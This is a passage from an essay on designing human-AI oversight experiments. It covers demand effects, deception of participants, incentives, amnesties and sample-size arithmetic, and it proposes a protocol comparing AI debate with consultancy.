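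Researchers can also compare two promising methods and tell participants truthfully that they don't know which is better. A participant who wants to help then doesn't know which method to favour in her answers. But the rival method has to be a serious one, because participants will probably guess the favourite if one tool is polished and the other barely works. Developing a good rival can take as much work as developing the original method, and researchers who do have a favourite can't honestly claim to be neutral.

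A cover story gives participants a false purpose for the study. For example, researchers might tell judges that a study of persuasion is about reading speed. The judges may then try to support the false hypothesis by reading faster, which could make them less accurate. Cover stories are also less useful than they seem in online studies, where most participants don't work out the real hypothesis even without one.

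### The dispute over deception

*The AI that wasn't* (Collins, 2025), an essay on human-AI experiments, distinguishes leaving information out, which most experiments have to do, from telling participants something false. It quotes the economist Andreas Ortmann, who says that active deception is "factually banned" in laboratory experimental economics. Some economics journals reject papers without review if the experiments used active deception.

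Economists worry about deception mainly because it can erode trust. People who suspect a trick behave differently, so a researcher who deceives participants can spoil her own results and other researchers' too. Someone who learns that her partner in a game was imaginary may doubt an honest researcher's instructions in a later study. This is more likely on websites such as Prolific, where many research teams draw on the same participants.

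Psychologists reply that some questions cannot be studied without deception. Murrie could not have measured how being hired by one side influenced forensic experts if the experts had known that the sides were imaginary. The American Psychological Association's ethics code accepts deception if the study's value justifies it and no effective honest alternative is feasible. Researchers must explain the deception to participants afterwards (debriefing) and let them withdraw their data.

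Debriefing addresses the ethical objection to deception but may make the practical one worse, because many participants learn from it that researchers sometimes lie. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether debriefed participants trust later studies less, and whether this changes their behaviour enough to matter.

Human-AI research has no general rule against deception. Collins describes a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people decided how to make a meal lower in carbohydrates with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves to control how often and how it was wrong. Collins has some sympathy for this because building a suitable AI used to be hard, but he doubts that participants in many such studies believed they were dealing with an AI.

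Rastogi and colleagues told participants that a model was 85% accurate, and chose the 15 practice questions to make this seem true. Its real accuracy was 70.8% on its training data and 66.5% on new data. They wanted people to trust the model too much. As they argued, a gap between stated and real accuracy can occur in practice when a model meets unfamiliar data, but a participant who later learns about the lie has good reason to ignore the accuracy figure in the next study.

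Today, researchers can often get the same control by saving real answers from a language model and selecting which ones to show. If a model is wrong on 5% of questions, about 200 questions will produce ten errors, and adding 30 of the correct answers gives a set with 75% accuracy. The researchers can then say truthfully that an AI wrote every answer and that they selected the set. The main drawback is that participants can't question the AI about its answers.

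Deception is easier to justify when an experiment studies participants' beliefs, as the experiments with sham AI do. A study of whether people catch an AI's errors rarely needs deception.

### Asking participants what they guessed

Researchers can check afterwards whether participants worked out the study's purpose. An open question, such as "What do you think this study was trying to find out?", should come before any list of possible hypotheses, because the list would reveal the answer. With five options, about a fifth of the participants who have no idea will also pick the right one by chance. It helps to ask which result the researchers wanted, since a participant may know the topic but be wrong about which direction they expected.

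On the psychologist Mark Rubin's Perceived Awareness of the Research Hypothesis scale, participants rate how much they agree with four statements about whether they knew what the researchers were trying to show. The scale measures how sure people feel, whether or not they are right, because a confident wrong guess can also change behaviour. If the people who felt surest show no larger effect than the rest, a demand effect is a less likely explanation.

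These questions take a minute or two, but participants may hide what they know, as they did in Nichols and Maner's study. A low score is therefore weak evidence that nobody knew.

It is tempting to exclude everyone who guessed correctly. But people may guess the hypothesis because the treatment worked on them, in which case excluding them removes a real effect. Suppose 100 people work alone and score 70% on average. Another 100 have an assistant, which raises half of them to 90% and leaves the other half at 70%. Their average is 80%, a true benefit of ten points. Now suppose 30 of those it helped notice how useful it was and conclude that the study is about its benefits. Without them, the assisted group's average is

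(20 × 90% + 50 × 70%) / 70 = 75.7%

The measured benefit falls to 5.7 points, although nobody tried to please the researchers. Clinical trials have a similar problem. The 2001 CONSORT statement, a reporting standard for trials, included an item on how researchers had checked whether blinding worked. The 2010 version dropped this item, partly because patients who recover tend to guess that they had the real drug.

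The main analysis should include all participants, with the awareness results reported beside it. A better check is to have different people read the instructions, without doing the task, and predict what the researchers hope to find. If most of them correctly name the favored method, the instructions reveal the hypothesis, and the researchers can rewrite them before the study begins.

A language model can do a rough version of this check cheaply. Researchers could give it the recruitment notice, instructions and questions, ask it 50 times which result the researchers expect, and compare the answers for two drafts. The comparison is more useful than the raw count, because a model that has read many similar papers may recognise a hypothesis that most participants would miss. The model also can't detect a researcher's tone of voice on a call. A few dozen human readers should check the final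 draft.

### Separating roles

The remaining safeguards limit what people who want a particular result can influence. An outside agency can recruit and pay the participants, so they don't depend on the researchers for their next job. The Gujarat audit reform gives this idea some support. But an agency isn't necessarily independent, as Surge AI's part in Bowman and colleagues' paper shows. The contract should fix the fee and any future work before the results are known, and the agency's coordinator should not know the hypothesis.

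Rechecks discourage careless or dishonest ratings, and a small share can be enough. If a rater invents *k* of her verdicts and the researchers recheck a random share *q* of all her work, the chance that they recheck at least one invented verdict is about

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If a participant invents 20 verdicts, rechecking 5% of the work would have a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and rechecking 10% would have an 88% chance. A second expert has to spend time rechecking that share of the work. Participants who know about the rechecks may also be more careful than the overseers they represent, so both arms need the same rechecks, at a rate that a real employer would use.

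Researchers can also have a stake in the result, and they can influence it by deciding whom to exclude. Writing the exclusion rules in advance prevents researchers from choosing them for their effect on the result. Where possible, the rules should use information from before assignment to an arm, because having an AI can change who fails a later attention check. If an unforeseen problem comes up, analysts can still agree on a new rule while working with shuffled data.

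*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. A study then needs about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect. The stricter threshold helps guard against chance findings but does not protect against demand effects.

### An amnesty for breaking the rules

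Participants who secretly used a chatbot won't say so if they expect to lose their pay. An amnesty removes that reason to lie. After paying everyone, the researchers ask whether they used AI, on which tasks and how much, and promise that the answers can't affect their pay or future work. Some participants will still be too embarrassed to admit it. But many of METR's developers admitted to withholding tasks, which suggests that people will often describe awkward behaviour when nobody punishes them.

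The answers allow a rough correction. If a share *c* of the control arm used AI and got the full benefit from it, then

true benefit = measured benefit / (1 − c)

If 30% of the control arm secretly uses the AI and the measured benefit is 2.8 points, the true benefit is 4 points. If only half of the secret users admit it, the corrected figure is 3.3 points, so a correction based on admitted use will usually be too small. Dropping the people who confess would be worse, because the control arm would lose its least patient or most AI-dependent members while the other arm kept people like them.

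Researchers who offer an amnesty give up the right to punish any rule-breaking that participants admit to. They should announce the amnesty only after the work is finished, since participants who know about it beforehand have less reason to obey the rules. Participants who return for later studies will expect another, so an amnesty works best with people who take part only once.

### Matching safeguards to threats

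The easiest safeguard that works depends partly on who the participants are. A sentence of neutral wording may be enough for strangers online, but not for contractors who talk to the researchers every week.

| Threat | Cheapest adequate safeguard | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous participants guess the hypothesis | Neutral wording, tested on a few outside readers | A short delay before the study |
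| Contractors learn what the researchers hope for | A coordinator who doesn't know the hypothesis, plus the bounding method on a few final tasks | The coordinator's pay and the extra tasks |
| People work harder because someone is watching | The same monitoring in both arms, over enough tasks for the effect to fade | Longer sessions |
| Participants expect the AI to help | Two unnamed models, or questions about expectations if one arm has no AI | Two models give no comparison with working alone; questions measure the problem without removing it |
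| An evaluator gains from one result | Evaluators without a stake, paid by a third party | They may know the system less well |
| Graders favour one arm | Unlabelled reports in random order | AI writing may still be recognisable |
| Analysts choose a convenient analysis | Exclusion rules written in advance and a trial run on shuffled data | Planning time |
| A bonus rewards agreement or exaggeration | Pay based on an answer key, with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities | Writing a reliable key |
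| The control arm secretly uses AI | Blocked copying and pasting, then an amnesty question after payment | Some people will not confess |
| People avoid tasks they must do without AI | Tasks chosen by the researchers, with enough pay to make up for losing AI | Higher fees and less natural work |

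## What would an oversight experiment built to resist these effects look like?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people get more help with hard questions from reading a debate between two AIs or from questioning a single AI (consultancy). The protocol proposed here would test this, but nobody has run it, and a pilot should check the numbers it assumes. Several steps follow *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the most detailed published guidance for such studies, though nobody has tested whether following it improves research.

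### The questions and the baseline

The researchers collect several hundred questions with two possible answers, in subjects such as contract law or medicine that few people know well. They finish the answer key before recording the AI's answer to each question. A pilot group answers the questions without AI, and the researchers drop any that most of the group get right.

The researchers choose 240 questions from the rest and divide them into 12 sets of 20. In each set, the AI's own answer is right 12 times and wrong 8 times. In the instructions, the researchers truthfully tell participants that an AI chose the answers, that it is right more often than wrong, and that the researchers selected the questions.

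Every judge sees which answer the AI chose. In the debate arm, one copy of the AI defends that answer and another argues for the alternative. In the consultancy arm, the AI defends its answer alone. Letting the consultant choose which answer to defend, which most earlier debate studies did not do, makes consultancy harder for debate to beat.

A judge who always accepts the AI's answer scores 60%. Simple deference of this kind is the baseline that an oversight method has to beat, and measuring it takes no participants. But the researchers set that 60% themselves when they chose the questions, so they should report accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. Suppose debate judges keep 85% of its right answers and reject 55% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is

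0.60 × 85% + 0.40 × 55% = 73%

which is 13 points better than deference. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same judges would score 82%, eight points worse than if they had accepted everything. At these rates, debate beats deference only while the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. Judges might trust a more reliable AI more, so the real threshold could differ.

### What the judges do

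An outside agency recruits and pays the judges, and its coordinator doesn't know what the researchers hope to find. Each judge first answers five practice questions alone, and anyone who fails a reading check leaves the study. A computer then groups the rest by practice score and experience with AI, and randomly assigns them to arms within each group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this for studies with fewer than 500 people.

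Each judge uses either debate or consultancy and never hears about the other method. The instructions call the material "AI-written arguments" and don't mention debate, oversight or safety. The screens look the same in both arms, and judges can ask one question per round. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of up to 100 words. In this design, the consultant gets 200 words per turn, so judges in both arms have the same amount to read.

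Judges answer once, after the arguments. Asking them beforehand too would show how far each one moved, but would also hint that the researchers expect a change. Random assignment lets researchers compare the arms without that first answer. Judges don't learn the correct answers until the study ends, because real overseers rarely get such feedback.

Each judge picks an answer and states the probability that it is right, from 50% to 100%. Afterwards the computer draws one of her questions, and her stated probability sets her chance of winning $20 under the binarized scoring rule. A judge who said 80% has a 96% chance of winning if her answer was right and a 36% chance if it was wrong. The instructions say only that an honest report gives her the best chance of winning, but the agency sends the formula to anyone who asks.

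Not showing participants the numerical details of their incentives can protect the results. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition with and without those details. Men were more overconfident than women when participants didn't see the numbers. When participants saw them, their reports moved towards the middle and the difference disappeared. In this protocol, such a shift would affect the confidence results but not accuracy, which depends only on the answer a judge picks.

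Some judges instead receive a flat $16, about what the chance of the prize is worth on average, so that only the link between pay and accuracy differs. This group also helps to check whether the scoring rule is worth using. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon suggests that payments based on such rules don't always produce better data than simply asking people.

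For a study of how people rely on AI, Kaur and colleagues considered paying participants extra for catching the AI's mistakes. They advised against it because the extra pay would encourage the behaviour that the researchers wanted to measure.

| What judges read about the expected result | Pay | Debate judges | Consultancy judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accuracy bonus | 60 | 60 |
| Nothing | Flat fee | 60 | 60 |
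| Debate should do better | Accuracy bonus | 36 | 36 |
| Debate should do worse | Accuracy bonus | 36 | 36 |

The last two rows adapt de Quidt and colleagues' weak demand treatments. In the "better" row, debate judges read that the researchers expect people shown these instructions to be more accurate than usual, while consultancy judges read "less accurate". The "worse" row swaps the two messages. Using the strong version of the treatments would mean asking some judges to get answers wrong as a favour, and the resulting sabotage would make the bounds too wide to be useful.

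Before the study starts, the researchers publish their exclusion rules and name one main outcome, the accuracy gap between the two arms in the first row. Everyone assigned to an arm stays in the main analysis, and each unanswered question counts as half right. The analysts write and test their code on a copy of the data with the arm labels shuffled. After payment, judges say what they thought the researchers wanted and whether they used another AI.

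### How many judges?

Suppose consultancy judges are right 65% of the time and debate judges 73%. If every judgment came from a different person, the number needed in each arm would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.73 × 0.27) / (0.73 − 0.65)² ≈ 520

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the study's power).

Twenty answers from one judge contain less information than 20 answers from 20 judges, because a careful judge tends to do well throughout. If the correlation between a judge's answers is 0.05, the required number grows by a factor of

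1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

The study then needs about 1,014 judgments per arm, or 51 judges answering 20 questions each. Recruiting 60 leaves a margin for dropouts and puts five judges on each of the 12 question sets.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. If the true figure were 0.15, each arm would need about 100 judges, so the researchers should estimate it in the pilot before they set the sample size. Giving each judge more questions is a poor substitute for recruiting more judges, because doubling the number of questions to 40 would only reduce the judges needed per arm from 51 to 38.

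The eight-point gap is slightly smaller than the nine or ten points in earlier debate studies, but it may still be optimistic. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that independent replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the original ones. Detecting a five-point gap (65% versus 70%) would require 134 judges in each arm.

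The same arithmetic shows what earlier studies could detect. Rahman and colleagues had 448 sessions per method, with each judge completing about seven to nine. With a correlation of 0.05 between sessions by the same judge, that was just enough to detect a ten-point gap. Carro and colleagues planned for at least 20 people in each of ten groups, assuming a medium-sized effect. Their reported percentages imply about 92 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges, with one judgment each. If the true gap were the nine points they observed, a direct comparison would have had about a one in five chance of detecting it.

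The proposed experiment needs 384 judges in total. Rahman and colleagues' sessions lasted about 11 minutes each, so 20 questions would take each judge nearly four hours, probably over two days. At $16 an hour plus an average of $16 for the bonus or flat fee, paying the judges would cost about $29,000 before the agency's charges.

### Bounds instead of a precise estimate

The researchers also want to know whether debate's advantage changes with pay or with what judges believe about the study. Statisticians call a change of this kind an interaction. Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) why interactions are so hard to measure. Let N be the total number of participants and σ the standard deviation of their scores. Comparing one half of the sample with the other has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of

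√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

An interaction is the difference between two such comparisons, each made within half of the sample. It therefore uses four averages, each from a quarter of the people, and has a standard error of

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The chance error in an estimate of the interaction is twice as large as in an estimate of the main effect. Since chance error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, an interaction as large as the main effect needs 2² = 4 times the total sample, and one half as large needs 4² = 16 times. The main comparison here needs 102 judges in total.

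| Change in debate's advantage | Example | Total judges needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 12 points in one group, 4 in the other | 408 |
| 4 points | 10 points and 6 points | 1,632 |
| 2 points | 9 points and 7 points | 6,528 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises planning for about four times the sample to test an interaction, which is enough only if the interaction is as large as the main effect. Gelman calculates that a study with 80% power for its main effect has 10% power for an interaction half that size. When such a study does find a significant interaction, it will, on average, overestimate it more than threefold.

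Among anonymous online judges, a demand effect on accuracy is probably closer to two points than to eight, so a precise estimate would take thousands of people. Bounding debate's advantage is easier and more useful, because it shows whether debate would still win if judges thought the researchers expected it to lose. The gap in the "worse" row is the lower bound, and the gap in the "better" row is the upper bound. Both bounds assume that the instructions outweigh whatever judges already believed.

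With 36 judges per arm, each bound has a margin of error of about 6.6 points. If debate's true advantage is eight points and the instructions change nothing, the lower bound has about a two in three chance of being clearly above zero. If the budget allows for extra judges, they would be most useful in the "worse" row, because it provides the harder test.

### Three invented results

The table shows debate's lead over consultancy, in percentage points, in three imaginary versions of the experiment.

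| Group | The effect survives | The effect reverses | The effect needs a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told nothing, accuracy bonus | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Told nothing, flat fee | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Told debate should do better | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Told debate should do worse | 7 | −7 | 8 |

If the effect remains, debate's advantage is between seven and ten points before allowing for sampling error, and judges' wish to please the researchers can't explain it. Other motives still might explain it. For example, judges may read debates more carefully because they find them more interesting. That would also help the developer in practice, as long as the interest lasted beyond 20 questions.

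If the effect reverses, the researchers can't say which method is better. The reversal shows that judges' beliefs about the study could have produced the original eight-point gap, but not that they did, since the judges who were told nothing may not have known what the researchers expected. Reading times may show how these beliefs affect the results. If judges who expected to do badly skipped through the arguments, a minimum reading time might make a second study more robust. The researchers should also check which method the uninformed judges guessed was expected to do better. If their guesses were evenly split, a demand effect is a less likely explanation for the original gap.

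If debate's advantage over consultancy appears only with a bonus, the researchers should look at each arm's accuracy before explaining it. Suppose debate judges score 73% with the bonus and 65% without it, while consultancy judges score about 65% either way. That would suggest judges need an incentive to work through two competing arguments. A developer who plans to pay reviewers a flat wage shouldn't expect the same benefit from debate unless something else, such as regular checks of their work, motivates them equally well.

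The nine-point difference between the two pay groups has a margin of error of about seven points, so it is probably real. If debate had led by four points under the flat fee, its lead would have been significant only with the bonus, but the five-point difference between the groups could easily be chance. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns that people very often mistake this pattern for evidence of an interaction. The sample a study needs depends on whether the researchers expect an effect to reverse, disappear or merely shrink, so *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes the three cases.

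### Staff raters and red-teamers

A company that asks its own staff to compare its model with a rival's may have only a dozen raters, so each has to rate both. The answers appear in random order without the models' names, and managers never see individual ratings. Staff may still recognise their own model's style. Researchers can test whether this makes them lenient by planting known errors of similar difficulty in both models' answers. If twelve raters each check 25 planted errors per model, that gives 300 checks per model. This is about enough to detect a drop in the share of errors caught from 80% in the rival's answers to 70% in the company's own, if the raters all favour their employer to a similar degree.

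Outside raters should check the same answers, because the errors in one model's answers might just be harder to see. The difference between staff and outsiders is also an interaction, so the sample is too small to measure it precisely, but a large difference would be visible.

Staff already know what the company hopes for, so they would not believe a message that the researchers expect its model to lose. Another approach, which De Quidt and colleagues tested, is to give both groups in a comparison the same demand treatment, so that their beliefs about the researchers' wishes are more alike. In their key-pressing task, all the resulting estimates of the effect of pay were within 10% of the ordinary estimate. Researchers could tell staff that the company expects them to find more errors than usual in both models.

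In a red-team exercise, the researchers randomly assign testers to two unnamed systems and pay them by the hour. They decide in advance what counts as an attempt and compare the same number of attempts on each system. An outside organisation receives the reports, under a contract that lets testers describe anything they find to both the developer and the regulator.

Experimenters can also add ten known faults to a test copy of each system to estimate how likely testers are to find and report a fault. If testers report seven of the ten, the best estimate is 70%. At that rate, if the exercise turns up no real faults, a prior 50% chance that the system has a serious fault would fall to about 23%. Ten faults give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 93%, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

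### A reporting checklist

These items draw on *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* and Kaur and colleagues' template for describing payments, with additions for demand effects and stakes.

- Who recruited and paid the participants, how often they had contact with the researchers, and whether any of them worked for the developer.
- The full instructions, including the recruitment notice, and what outside readers thought the researchers expected.
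- The base pay, the reason for choosing it, the exact rule for any bonus, the maximum bonus, and the average and median amounts that people actually received.
- Who knew which arm was which, listed separately for participants, coordinators, graders and analysts.
- The AI model's version and settings, and how often its own answers were right.
- Accuracy for each arm, for simple deference, and separately for the AI's right and wrong answers.
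- The number of people who joined, dropped out and were excluded in each arm, with results before and after exclusions.
- The correlation between answers from the same person, which the next team will need to plan its sample.
- What participants guessed about the purpose, what they expected of the AI, and how many admitted using another AI.
- The bounds from any demand treatments, with their margins of error.
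- The published plan, every departure from it, and any money, model access or veto over publication that an AI company had.

### Would the study still resemble real oversight?

A critic could reply that these precautions remove much of what makes oversight difficult. Real reviewers often know who built the system, talk to its developers and work for months with few errors to find. The judges in this protocol spend four hours with an AI that is wrong 40% of the time, and they never learn what the work is for. A method that helps these judges might not help real reviewers.

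Many of the safeguards don't affect the judges' experience. A judge can't tell, for example, whether the analysts worked on shuffled data or the researchers published their exclusion rules. Other safeguards remove things that exist only because there is a study, such as hints about which method the researchers prefer, so removing them doesn't make the study less realistic.

If a study aims to predict how a particular company's reviewers will perform, it should reproduce the salaries, deadlines, loyalty to the employer and trust built up over months that are part of the job. For example, a company that pays a flat wage should treat the flat-fee arms as its main comparison.

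The critic is right that the protocol can't show how well a method will hold up over time, because it can't reproduce months of routine work. A developer could test that next by randomly assigning each item in its normal review queue to debate or consultancy for several months. To compare how many planted errors reviewers miss, the developer might want 500 planted errors per method. If one item in 200 contained a planted error, the two methods together would require 200,000 reviewed items. A team of 50 reviewers who each checked 40 items a day would need 100 working days.
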